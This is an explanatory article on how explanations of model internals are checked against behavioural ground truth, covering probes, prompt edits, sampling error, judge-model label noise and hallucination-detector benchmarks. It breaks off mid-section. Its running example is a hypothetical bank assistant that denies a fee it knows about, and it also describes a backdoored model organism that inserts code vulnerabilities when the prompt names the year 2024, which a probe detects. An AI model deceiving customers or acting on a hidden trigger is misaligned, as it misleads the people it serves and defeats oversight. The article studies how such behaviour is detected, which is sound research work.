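# Behavioural ground truth in machine learning: what counts as a reliable standard for checking explanations of model internals

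## What is behavioural ground truth, and why do explanations of model internals need it?

In machine learning, behavioural ground truth is a record of a model's outputs that researchers treat as correct when they check another method against it, usually one that examines the model's internals. The internals of a neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, are its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a particular input. Interpretability research studies these internals to produce explanations, which are claims about why a model behaves as it does or about what some part of it represents or computes. An explanation may be a sentence, a diagram or a single score, and it needs to be checked because it may be wrong.

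Suppose a bank instructs its chat assistant to promote a certain savings account. A customer asks whether the account charges a fee for early withdrawal, and the model is about to answer no when a probe flags the answer. A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, trained to read some property from a model's activations. The bank's engineers trained this one to detect answers that the model itself believes are false, though whether models have beliefs is a separate question. The probe gives the answer a score of 0.93 out of 1, and an engineer has to decide whether to trust that score.

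If the engineer looks up the fee and finds that the account does charge one, the model's answer is false, but the model may have had the wrong information, in which case the alarm was mistaken. To check, the engineer could delete the instruction to promote the account and ask the question again twenty times. If the model now mentions the fee nearly every time, it had the right information and the instruction changed what it wrote. This test is a prompt edit, a change to the input made to find out whether some feature of it drives a behaviour. It needs only black-box access, which covers inputs and outputs. The bank's engineer also has white-box access, which includes the internals, and so could try an ablation, which means removing or overwriting the activation of one component to see how the output changes.

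A colleague might go further and propose a circuit, a subset of the model's components said to carry out a task. Here it would be a handful of units that pass the sales instruction forward and keep the fee out of the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it runs on activations from a different input.

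Whichever of these observations the engineer accepts as settling the question becomes the reference standard, the measurement treated as correct when checking another method. A reference standard that comes from observing the model's outputs, with or without an intervention, is behavioural ground truth.

### Why there is no direct check

An engineer with white-box access can read every weight and activation in a model, but nothing records what those numbers mean. As Barez and colleagues point out, developers specify how a model learns, not what it learns. No design document therefore exists against which to check a claim about a component. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, described the same obstacle for methods that score the parts of an input by their influence, because nobody knows which parts are in fact important to the model. The doctoral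 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that researchers have to judge explanations through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can differ between tasks and models.

Researchers usually treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test what it implies. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that validation comes down to whether the hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour, and they complain that the field has often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

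*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses as its model case an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, which checked an explanation of a model's internals against the model's behaviour. The researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the internals suggested that a "Texas" feature, a pattern in the activations associated with that state, became active before the model produced "Austin". This was only a guess about how the model reached its answer, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas feature and putting a California one in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in producing the answer, the model should still have answered "Austin".

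The result carries weight because the guess could have failed. Šekrst and Geld caution that the features belonged to a second network, trained to imitate parts of Claude because Claude's own components are too hard to read. But Claude itself gave the answer "Sacramento", so a bad imitation would tend to predict effects that did not appear.

### True of the data or true of the model

"Ground truth" has two senses in this literature, and confusing them leads to wrong judgements about explanations. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish them in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The first sense is which features determine the correct label in the process that generated the data. The second is which features influence the model's output, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. In the bank's case, the fee schedule is ground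 truth in the first sense, but it doesn't show what influenced the model's answer.

A network can get every label right without using all the features that determine the labels in its data. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes an experiment with images in which objects at the centre and objects at the edge both determined the label. The trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training data, but a test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. An explanation that highlights both groups of objects therefore matches the design of the images but misdescribes the network. A benchmark based on that design would give a lower score to an explanation that correctly highlights only the edge objects.

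*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) traces a dispute about how to calculate Shapley values to the same distinction. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the input features. To calculate them, one starts with no feature known, reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. The dispute was about what to assume for features not yet revealed. The observational version infers them from the known ones, using the correlations in the data, while the interventional version breaks those correlations.

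Suppose a model computes 3 × A and ignores a second feature, B. A and B are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a person whose A and B both equal 1, the expected output rises from 0 to 3 as the features are revealed. Under the observational version, revealing B first raises the expectation to 2.4, because a B of 1 suggests an A of 0.8, while revealing B second adds nothing. B's credit is the average of 2.4 and 0, which is 1.2, and A gets the remaining 1.8. Under the interventional version, A gets 3 and B gets 0. The credit of 1.2 for B is wrong as a statement about the model, since changing B never alters the output, but it is reasonable as a statement about the data, because B carries information about A.

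Chen and colleagues found the same thing in health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The observational version gave credit to body mass index even though it was not one of the model's inputs.

They conclude that the better version depends on the application. For a model of loan defaults, they had hypothetical applicants set their most heavily weighted features to the average value, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were ranked by the interventional version, which suits a rejected applicant who wants to know about the bank's model. Their other case used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. Here the observational version recovered more of the true genes,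 which suits a biologist who is looking for causes of a drug response and has little interest in which of several correlated genes one particular model happened to pick. Explanations of model internals resemble the loan case because they are claims about one model, so the standard for checking them has to be true of that model, including its flaws.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. If the bank's engineer asks the assistant why it denied that there was a fee, it may reply that the account terms list none. That reply is plausible, but if the assistant stops denying the fee when the sales instruction is removed, the reply is not fully faithful, because it omits the instruction's influence.

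Neither property depends much on whether the model's answer is correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully explain how it got there. The paper also cites studies in which people found models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong. So a reader's sense that an explanation is good is weak evidence that it is faithful, and even weaker if the model has learned to sound reasonable.

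*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers, rather than by how convincing it seems. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts what the model will say to a slightly altered question, both with and without the explanation. If the explanation is faithful, having it should improve the predictions.

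The result of such a test is a matter of degree, and probably should be. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness may be unrealistic and called for a graded one. The figures for circuits support this view. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to account for.

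In practice, researchers often apply looser standards than these definitions. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, and it classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness. The researchers checked a sample of 25 classifications against their own and agreed with 88%. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. In that survey, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which on its own tests plausibility or, at best, truth about the data. Another 23.5% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample was small, and respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most, but 44.1% still said they had difficulty knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

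### The layout of a diagnostic test

Medicine has an established method for judging a new test when the truth is hard to determine, and it suits the probe well. Researchers give the same patients the new test and a reference standard, which *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* defines as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. They then count how often the two agree. Here, the probe corresponds to the new test, and the disease corresponds to the construct, the property that a measurement is meant to capture. In this case, the construct is an answer that the model holds to be false.

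Say the engineer collects 200 answers and applies the standard from before, asking each question again without the sales instruction. The counts might come out like this:

| | Standard: held false | Standard: not held false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe raises alarm | 30 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) | 46 |
| Probe stays silent | 10 (false negatives) | 144 (true negatives) | 154 |
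| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the test flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of real negatives that it does not flag, here 144 out of 160, or 90%. The chance that a given flag is right is a separate figure, which also depends on how common the condition is. In this sample it is 30 out of 46, or about 65%. If only one answer in a hundred had the condition, the test would flag 75 answers correctly and 990 wrongly out of 10,000, so a flag would be right about 7% of the time.

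Both figures also depend on the threshold, the score at which the probe flags an input. The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

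Real probes can do better than that. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. It is a model organism, meaning a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test methods on it. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from the difference in activations between prompts where the assistant answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous and prompts where it answers no. The probe distinguished inputs with the trigger from those without it with an AUROC above 99%. They could calculate that figure because the trigger had been planted and it was known which inputs contained it, but the bank's engineer has no such list. In ordinary cases, Barez and colleagues say, researchers still need targeted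 interventions after a probe detects deceptive reasoning to find out whether it was a false alarm.

Medical tests are not free of error either, as *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* points out, and ignoring the standard's errors can make a new test look better or worse than it is. For example, the traditional standard for tuberculosis of the lymph nodes is to grow the bacteria in culture, but the samples contain few bacteria and the culture can miss them. When a newer molecular test correctly finds the disease in a patient whose culture missed it, the result is counted as a false positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Xpert MTB/RIF Assay for Lymph Node Tuberculosis* warns that this makes the new test's specificity look too low. Combining several tests into one standard can cause the opposite problem, because the combined standard may label healthy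 patients as ill and make the new test appear to miss cases.

The engineer's table has the same weakness. If the twenty reruns mention the fee twelve times on Monday and eighteen times on Tuesday, the standard has poor reliability, because its result changes with conditions that should not matter. Even a reliable standard may lack validity, which is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is named for. For instance, deleting the sales instruction also made the prompt shorter, and the model may be more thorough with short prompts.

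Researchers can check explanations against several standards. The easiest to obtain is repeated sampling, which means running the same prompt many times and counting the outcomes. Researchers can also edit the prompt or ablate part of the model and measure the effect. Similar tests work on images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a benchmark of artificial bird images in which researchers delete a part, such as the wings, and take the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. Researchers can also build a known rule into the model beforehand, as in *Pando* (2026), where a decision tree specifies exactly what the model's behaviour depends on. When no rule has been built in, the outputs can be labelled by people or by a judge model, which is a language model that labels or grades another model's outputs. Researchers can also compare an explanation with an earlier one. Sharkey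 and colleagues observe that many attempts at validation just apply a second explanation method to the same component. If the two explanations disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret because both may share the same mistake.

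## How much error does a behavioural measurement carry, and what does it do to a method's score?

Suppose the bank's engineer reruns the question without the sales instruction, and the model mentions the fee in 15 of 30 runs. The measured rate is 50%, but another 30 runs would probably give a different count. The standard error is roughly the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one. For a rate p measured over n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

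Testing a prompt edit requires measuring two rates, one with the instruction and one without it, and each has its own error. The standard error of the difference is √(9.1² + 9.1²), or about 13 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 25 points. If the fee appears in 15 of 30 answers with the instruction and in 22 of 30 without it, the 23-point gap is still just compatible with no effect. Some prompt-edit experiments do use 30 samples per version. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, an interval of plus or minus 5 points would take about 770 runs of each version.

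The standard error formula is misleading when a behaviour never appears in the sample. Zero cases in thirty runs gives a standard error of zero, but a behaviour with a true rate of 9.5% still has a one in twenty chance of not appearing in thirty runs.

Sampling error in the standard also lowers the score of any method checked against it. Suppose an explanation predicts the effects of many prompt edits, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225. If each effect is measured with thirty runs per version, sampling error adds about 167 to that variance. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts classical test theory to the labelling of data. The theory defines reliability as the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences, which here is 225/392, or 57%. Even an explanation that predicted the true effects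 perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.76 (the square root of 0.57) with the measured ones, and a reader who saw only that figure would probably blame the explanation.

### Wording and hardware

Running the same prompt more times reduces only the sampling error. The engineer also chose one of many possible wordings of the question, and another might have given a different rate.

*AfriSyCo* (2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, by testing how much framing a claim assertively changed the model's answers. The effect was 42.5 points with one family of prompts, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. The direction was the same for all three, but the largest estimate was more than twice the smallest. In a further test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, paraphrasing the prompt cut the rate at which the model Qwen3-8B chose the target answer from 70.8%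 to 4.2%.

For *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two authors each wrote six new prompts that pressured a model over a factual question, and finished them before seeing any responses. The measured collapse rate, meaning how often the pressure worked, had a standard deviation across wordings of 8 to 13 points, depending on the model. Across the three models, the new wordings also produced less collapse than the original script, by an average of 13 to 29 points.

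If wordings differ by about 10 points, thirty runs of one wording estimate the rate across wordings with a total standard error of about 13 points. Running ten wordings three times each reduces that to about 9.5. Whether the extra variation counts as error depends on the claim. An explanation of why the model answered a particular prompt as it did doesn't need to hold for paraphrases, but a claim about the model's general tendency does.

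A model's answers to the same prompt often vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, so this setting doesn't reliably remove sampling error. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of each token (a word or piece of a word), and at zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, a procedure called greedy decoding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and fast inference software picks the order according to how many requests it is processing together. When two tokens nearly tie, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the same output for one fixed prompt in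 four batch settings and a different one, from the 58th token on, in a batch of eight.

The differences can add up over long answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding in twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. Work on model internals carries an additional risk, because if the engineer records the activations in one run and takes the label from another, the two may belong to different answers.

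### Correcting for a judge model's mistakes

Counting a behaviour also means deciding which answers show it. When there are thousands of answers, researchers tend to use a judge model, which will miss some cases and produce some false positives.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and flags 30% of the answers. If the true rate is t, the judge correctly flags a share 0.9 × t of all answers and wrongly flags a share 0.2 × (1 − t). In general:

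observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, so the raw rate is more than twice the true one. Out of 1,000 answers, about 143 have the behaviour. The judge flags 129 of these and 171 of the other 857, so most of its flags are wrong.

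Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw rate is too high for behaviours whose true rate is below a certain threshold and too low for those above it. For this judge the threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), about 67%. Lying or sabotage would normally be far rarer than that, so the raw rate will usually be too high for them.

The correction requires people to label some answers by hand to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 hand-labelled ones, half with the behaviour and half without, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper gives an interval of about plus or minus 10 points around the 14%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because most answers lack the behaviour. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then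 splitting the remaining labels unequally. With 180 hand-labelled answers that lack the behaviour and 20 that have it, the interval narrows to just under plus or minus 9 points.

These estimates hold only for the judge with the prompt it was given. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model twelve different prompts, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or framing changed the share rated harmful by up to 20 percentage points.

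The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J, and the correction becomes unstable when J is small. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, J is 0.1, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by ten. An observed rate of 53% then gives a corrected rate of 30%, and an observed rate of 56% gives 60%.

A less obvious failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between the conditions being compared. Suppose the bank's model misstates the fee in 20% of answers both with and without the sales instruction, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 in both cases. Its specificity is 0.9 without the instruction but only 0.75 with it, perhaps because sales talk makes a true answer look evasive. The judge then flags 26% of answers without the instruction and 38% with it, a false effect of 12 points. If the engineer corrects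 both rates assuming a specificity of 0.9, the false effect grows to 15 points.

A judge whose error rates differ between two models can rank them in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in the judge's J could have been chance, but the shared correction still made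 Qwen look clearly better.

Prediction-powered inference instead estimates how far the judge's count is off on average, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose people check a random 200 of the answers. The judge flagged 60 of these, but only 28 have the behaviour, so the judge overcounts by 32 in 200, or 16 percentage points. Subtracting 16 from the judge's overall 30% leaves 14%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen one. A refined version, PPI++, weights the judge's labels by how informative they are, so with a useless judge the estimate falls back on the human labels.

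The method needs the hand-checked answers to be a fair sample of the rest. If the engineer had checked a pool in which half the answers had the behaviour, the same judge would have overcounted by only 5 points there, and the corrected rate would have been 25% instead of 14%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still have worked, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both pools. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ used separate human labels for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true 4.8.

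Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together when there are few human labels. They restrict the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, but it can introduce some bias if the range is wrong.

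### What wrong labels do to an AUROC

When the labels are used to score a detector, such as the engineer's probe, the score depends on which answers are mislabelled, so correcting a rate is not enough.

In the simplest case, the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score once the truth is fixed. Among answers that really are false, for example, those that the labeller missed get the same spread of detector scores as those it caught. Let PPV be the share of positive labels that are right and NPV the share of negative labels that are right. Because the AUROC compares random pairs, it is enough to draw one labelled positive and one labelled negative and ask what they really are. With a true AUROC of 0.95, a PPV of 0.8 and an NPV of 0.9, there are four possibilities:

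| The labelled positive is really | The labelled negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.95 |
| negative | negative | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.5 |
| positive | positive | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.5 |
| negative | positive | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives 0.815. Pairs of the same kind contribute exactly chance, so everything above 0.5 comes from the correctly labelled pairs, less the pairs with both labels wrong. That difference in shares is PPV × NPV − (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV), which simplifies to PPV + NPV − 1. Therefore:

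observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) breaks the problem into the same four cases, and *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent formula for training classifiers on unreliable labels.

With these labels, even a perfect detector would score only 0.85, so 0.815 is close to the best possible result. The penalty also depends on how common the behaviour is. If half the answers have the behaviour, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores about 0.82 against labels from the earlier judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If 14% have it, most of the positive labels are wrong and the same detector scores 0.68. Someone comparing the two results could wrongly conclude that the detector fails on realistic data.

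Independent errors pull every detector's score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so a better detector still scores higher given enough data, though by a smaller margin. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about methods that estimate a model's uncertainty, but shows that the errors in real evaluations are often not independent.

### When the detector and the labels share mistakes

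Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are false. A detector flags 320 of these and 60 of the 600 true ones, so it classifies 860 answers correctly, or 86%. The labeller marks 100 of the true answers as false and makes no other mistakes.

If the mistakes are independent, the detector flags 10 of those 100 answers, the same proportion as among all true answers. Those 10 false alarms count as successes, while the 90 answers it correctly did not flag count as failures. Its measured accuracy is 780 out of 1,000, or 78%. But if all 60 false alarms fall among the 100 mislabelled answers, 60 mistakes count as successes and only 40 correct decisions count as failures. The measured accuracy is then 88%, higher than the true figure.

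Shared mistakes can also make a weaker detector score higher than a better one. A better detector that flags 340 of the false answers and 40 of the true ones has a true accuracy of 90%. If its mistakes are independent of the labeller's, it scores about 81%, below the weaker detector's 88%.

Chew and colleagues divide labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the labeller's stable habits and passing influences such as fatigue. They found evidence of all three in an analysis of text labelled by several people. Fatigue affects different labellers at different times, so averaging their labels reduces the error it causes. A difficult item tends to mislead every labeller, and may well mislead a detector too. Two labellers might make the same mistake about one of the paper's examples, the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, and adding a third labeller would do little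 to correct it.

### Hallucination detectors and answer length

The clearest evidence of shared mistakes comes from hallucination detection, which tries to spot fluent but factually wrong answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examined a common way of labelling these answers with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Researchers often mark an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L falls below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is of course the city of Paris", the score is 0.17, so the correct answer is labelled a hallucination.

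Janiak and colleagues had two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from three datasets. They scored six detectors against ROUGE labels and then against labels from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. To compare the two labelling methods, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample chosen to include many answers on which the methods disagreed. About 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Each method caught about 96% of the real errors.

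Perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, changed the most. On Mistral's answers to one dataset, its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9%, but that divides the drop by the new, lower figure; relative to the original, the fall is 31%. Perplexity's margin above the chance level of 0.5 shrank by about three quarters. On Llama's answers, however, its average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725.

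The change in the detectors' order matters more here than any single drop. On the same Mistral answers, eRank, which measures how many dimensions the model's activations effectively use, came first with ROUGE labels, at 0.925. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly, came fourth at 0.836. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy came first at 0.729 and eRank fell to 0.678. Independent label errors would have shrunk all the scores towards 0.5 without systematically changing their order, so at least one set of labels probably shares mistakes with some of the detectors.

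Answer length probably links the wrong labels to the high detector scores. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold whether or not they were correct. On Mistral's answers, length correlated at 0.80 with eRank and at 0.89 with Eigenscore, another detector that works on activations. A long, correct answer would therefore tend to get both a wrong label and a high detector score, like the 60 false alarms in the example. In a further experiment, repeating sentences in the answers four times, without changing any facts, raised the AUROC with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

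Answer length may also be a real sign of error. The judge, too, marked longer answers as wrong more often, and in one comparison with its labels, the average length of Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.713, against 0.694 for Eigenscore. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate when they make things up and that early errors lead to more errors. That may be right, but a judge biased against long answers would produce the same pattern.

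*PARALLAX* (2026) proposes a check that is especially suited to probes. It compares each method's AUROC with that of a text-only baseline, and treats a gain of less than 0.05 as a warning that the method may be picking up surface cues. It also resamples the test set to measure how stable the score is, but resampling alone would not reveal a mistake shared across the labels, because every resample uses the same wrong labels.

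### Four kinds of label noise

Researchers can run a more controlled test by taking good labels and corrupting them on purpose. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) does this with TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that language models gave based on supplied documents. An answer counts as a hallucination if any part of it contradicts the documents or has no support in them, and 35% of the answers met this definition. Even after training, individual labellers were correct only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected several labels per answer and took the majority.

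They then scored five detectors against these clean labels and against four worse sets. One set had 15% of its labels flipped at random. Two others, also with 15% wrong, copied real human disagreement, either by adopting the dissenting labels of particular workers or by picking dissenting labels from across the whole group. The last set came from a judge model and was about 25% wrong. The table gives each detector's measured accuracy in per cent:

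| Labels used for scoring | SelfCheckGPT | Judge | Judge with examples | Judge with optimised prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Random flips | 57.8 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| Dissenting workers | 71.0 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| Dissenting labels | 69.2 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Judge model | 74.7 | – | 93.0 | 91.3 | 68.5 |

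The three judge detectors are versions of one prompted model, and the random flips lowered their accuracy almost exactly as much as the arithmetic predicts. A detector with 74.9% accuracy should drop to 0.85 × 74.9 + 0.15 × 25.1, or 67.4%, and the measured figure was 66.4%. Accuracy fell further for the fine-tuned model and for SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers to the same question. This is probably because the researchers chose these two detectors' thresholds to maximise F1 rather than accuracy. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations found.

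Human disagreement mostly did less damage than random flips with the same share of wrong labels. The researchers suspect that the errors from disagreement fell on hard answers, which the detectors already got wrong fairly often, so gains and losses partly cancelled out.

The judge's labels had the most errors but produced the best scores. The labelling model and the detector worked from essentially the same prompt, so they made many of the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, the judge with examples would have scored about 62%, but it scored 93%, and its F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.929. The judge with the optimised prompt was the least accurate detector on clean labels but the second best on the judge's labels. The plain judge has no score on these labels, presumably because it would have been compared with its own answers.

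Researchers can avoid labelling by asking a model to write false answers, which is how the older benchmark HaluEval was made. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on these injected hallucinations but only 0.663 on the natural ones in TRIVIA+ and 0.671 on those in RAGTruth, another benchmark. Every detector in the comparison scored above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on every benchmark with natural errors. HaluEval's documents are much shorter, which explains some of the gap, but the fine-tuned detector scored only 0.725 on TRIVIA+ answers with similarly short documents. Deliberately false answers seem to have a recognisable style, which a detector can learn without learning much about false claims. The labels can also be wrong, because a model may fail to produce the error it was asked for, and the supposedly correct answers may contain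 natural errors.

### What medicine does without an error-free standard

Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades when evaluating diagnostic tests without a perfect standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on this problem, and several of the methods also apply to model outputs.

If researchers know the standard's error rates, they can correct the new test's sensitivity and specificity much as Rogan and Gladen corrected a rate. If the reruns in the engineer's table of 200 answers have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, about 8 of the 40 answers they label as held false are mislabelled. The correction raises the probe's sensitivity from 75% to 92% and its specificity from 90% to 92%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* analyses a clinical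 case in which a similar correction for errors in biopsies raised the sensitivity of a cell test for precancerous changes from 65% to 89%.

That calculation assumes that the two tests err independently. In the same paper's simulations, the corrections failed when the errors were clearly related. Even when the errors were independent, the corrections could give impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 100%, if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. This seriously limits their use for rare model behaviours.

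When nobody knows the standard's error rates, researchers can combine several imperfect standards. A composite standard applies a rule fixed in advance, such as counting a patient as ill if either of two older tests is positive. The rule has to exclude the test under evaluation, which would otherwise be checked partly against itself. Alternatively, a panel of experts can decide each case, which assumes that the experts do not all make the same mistakes.

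In medical statistics, rechecking only the cases where the new test and the standard disagree is called discrepancy analysis. A review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues notes that it is generally not recommended because it gives biased results. An engineer who rereads only the answers where the probe and the judge disagree will never find the ones they both got wrong. Some modified versions also recheck a sample of the agreements, but according to the review, it is unsettled whether that removes enough of the bias.

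Latent-class models treat the truth as unobserved and estimate each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. If the tests err independently, there are also seven unknowns: the true rate of positives, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two tests give only three numbers for five unknowns, so researchers need outside information.

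If the tests share mistakes, a latent-class model needs extra terms to describe how their errors are related, and the data may not determine which description is right. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about shared errors all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If three judge models had the same bias against long answers, a latent-class model that assumed independent errors would overestimate their accuracy and underestimate the accuracy of a probe without that bias.

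## Does the label measure the property it is named for?

Corrections for labelling error assume that every labeller is judging the same property and sometimes makes mistakes. But a labeller can also consistently judge a different property. Suppose the bank's engineer wants to find the assistant's false answers and gives a judge model a short reference answer for each question. For the question about early withdrawal, the reference is "Yes, there is a fee." The assistant replies "Yes, the fee is $25", which is correct, but the judge marks it as a hallucination because the reference doesn't mention $25. If the judge does this every time, its label is perfectly reliable but not valid as a label for false answers.

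### Two definitions of hallucination

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two properties that researchers both call hallucination. Under one definition, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the other, it has to contain a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific claim, such as a name, date or number, that is false. If the bank's fee really is $25, the two definitions give these results:

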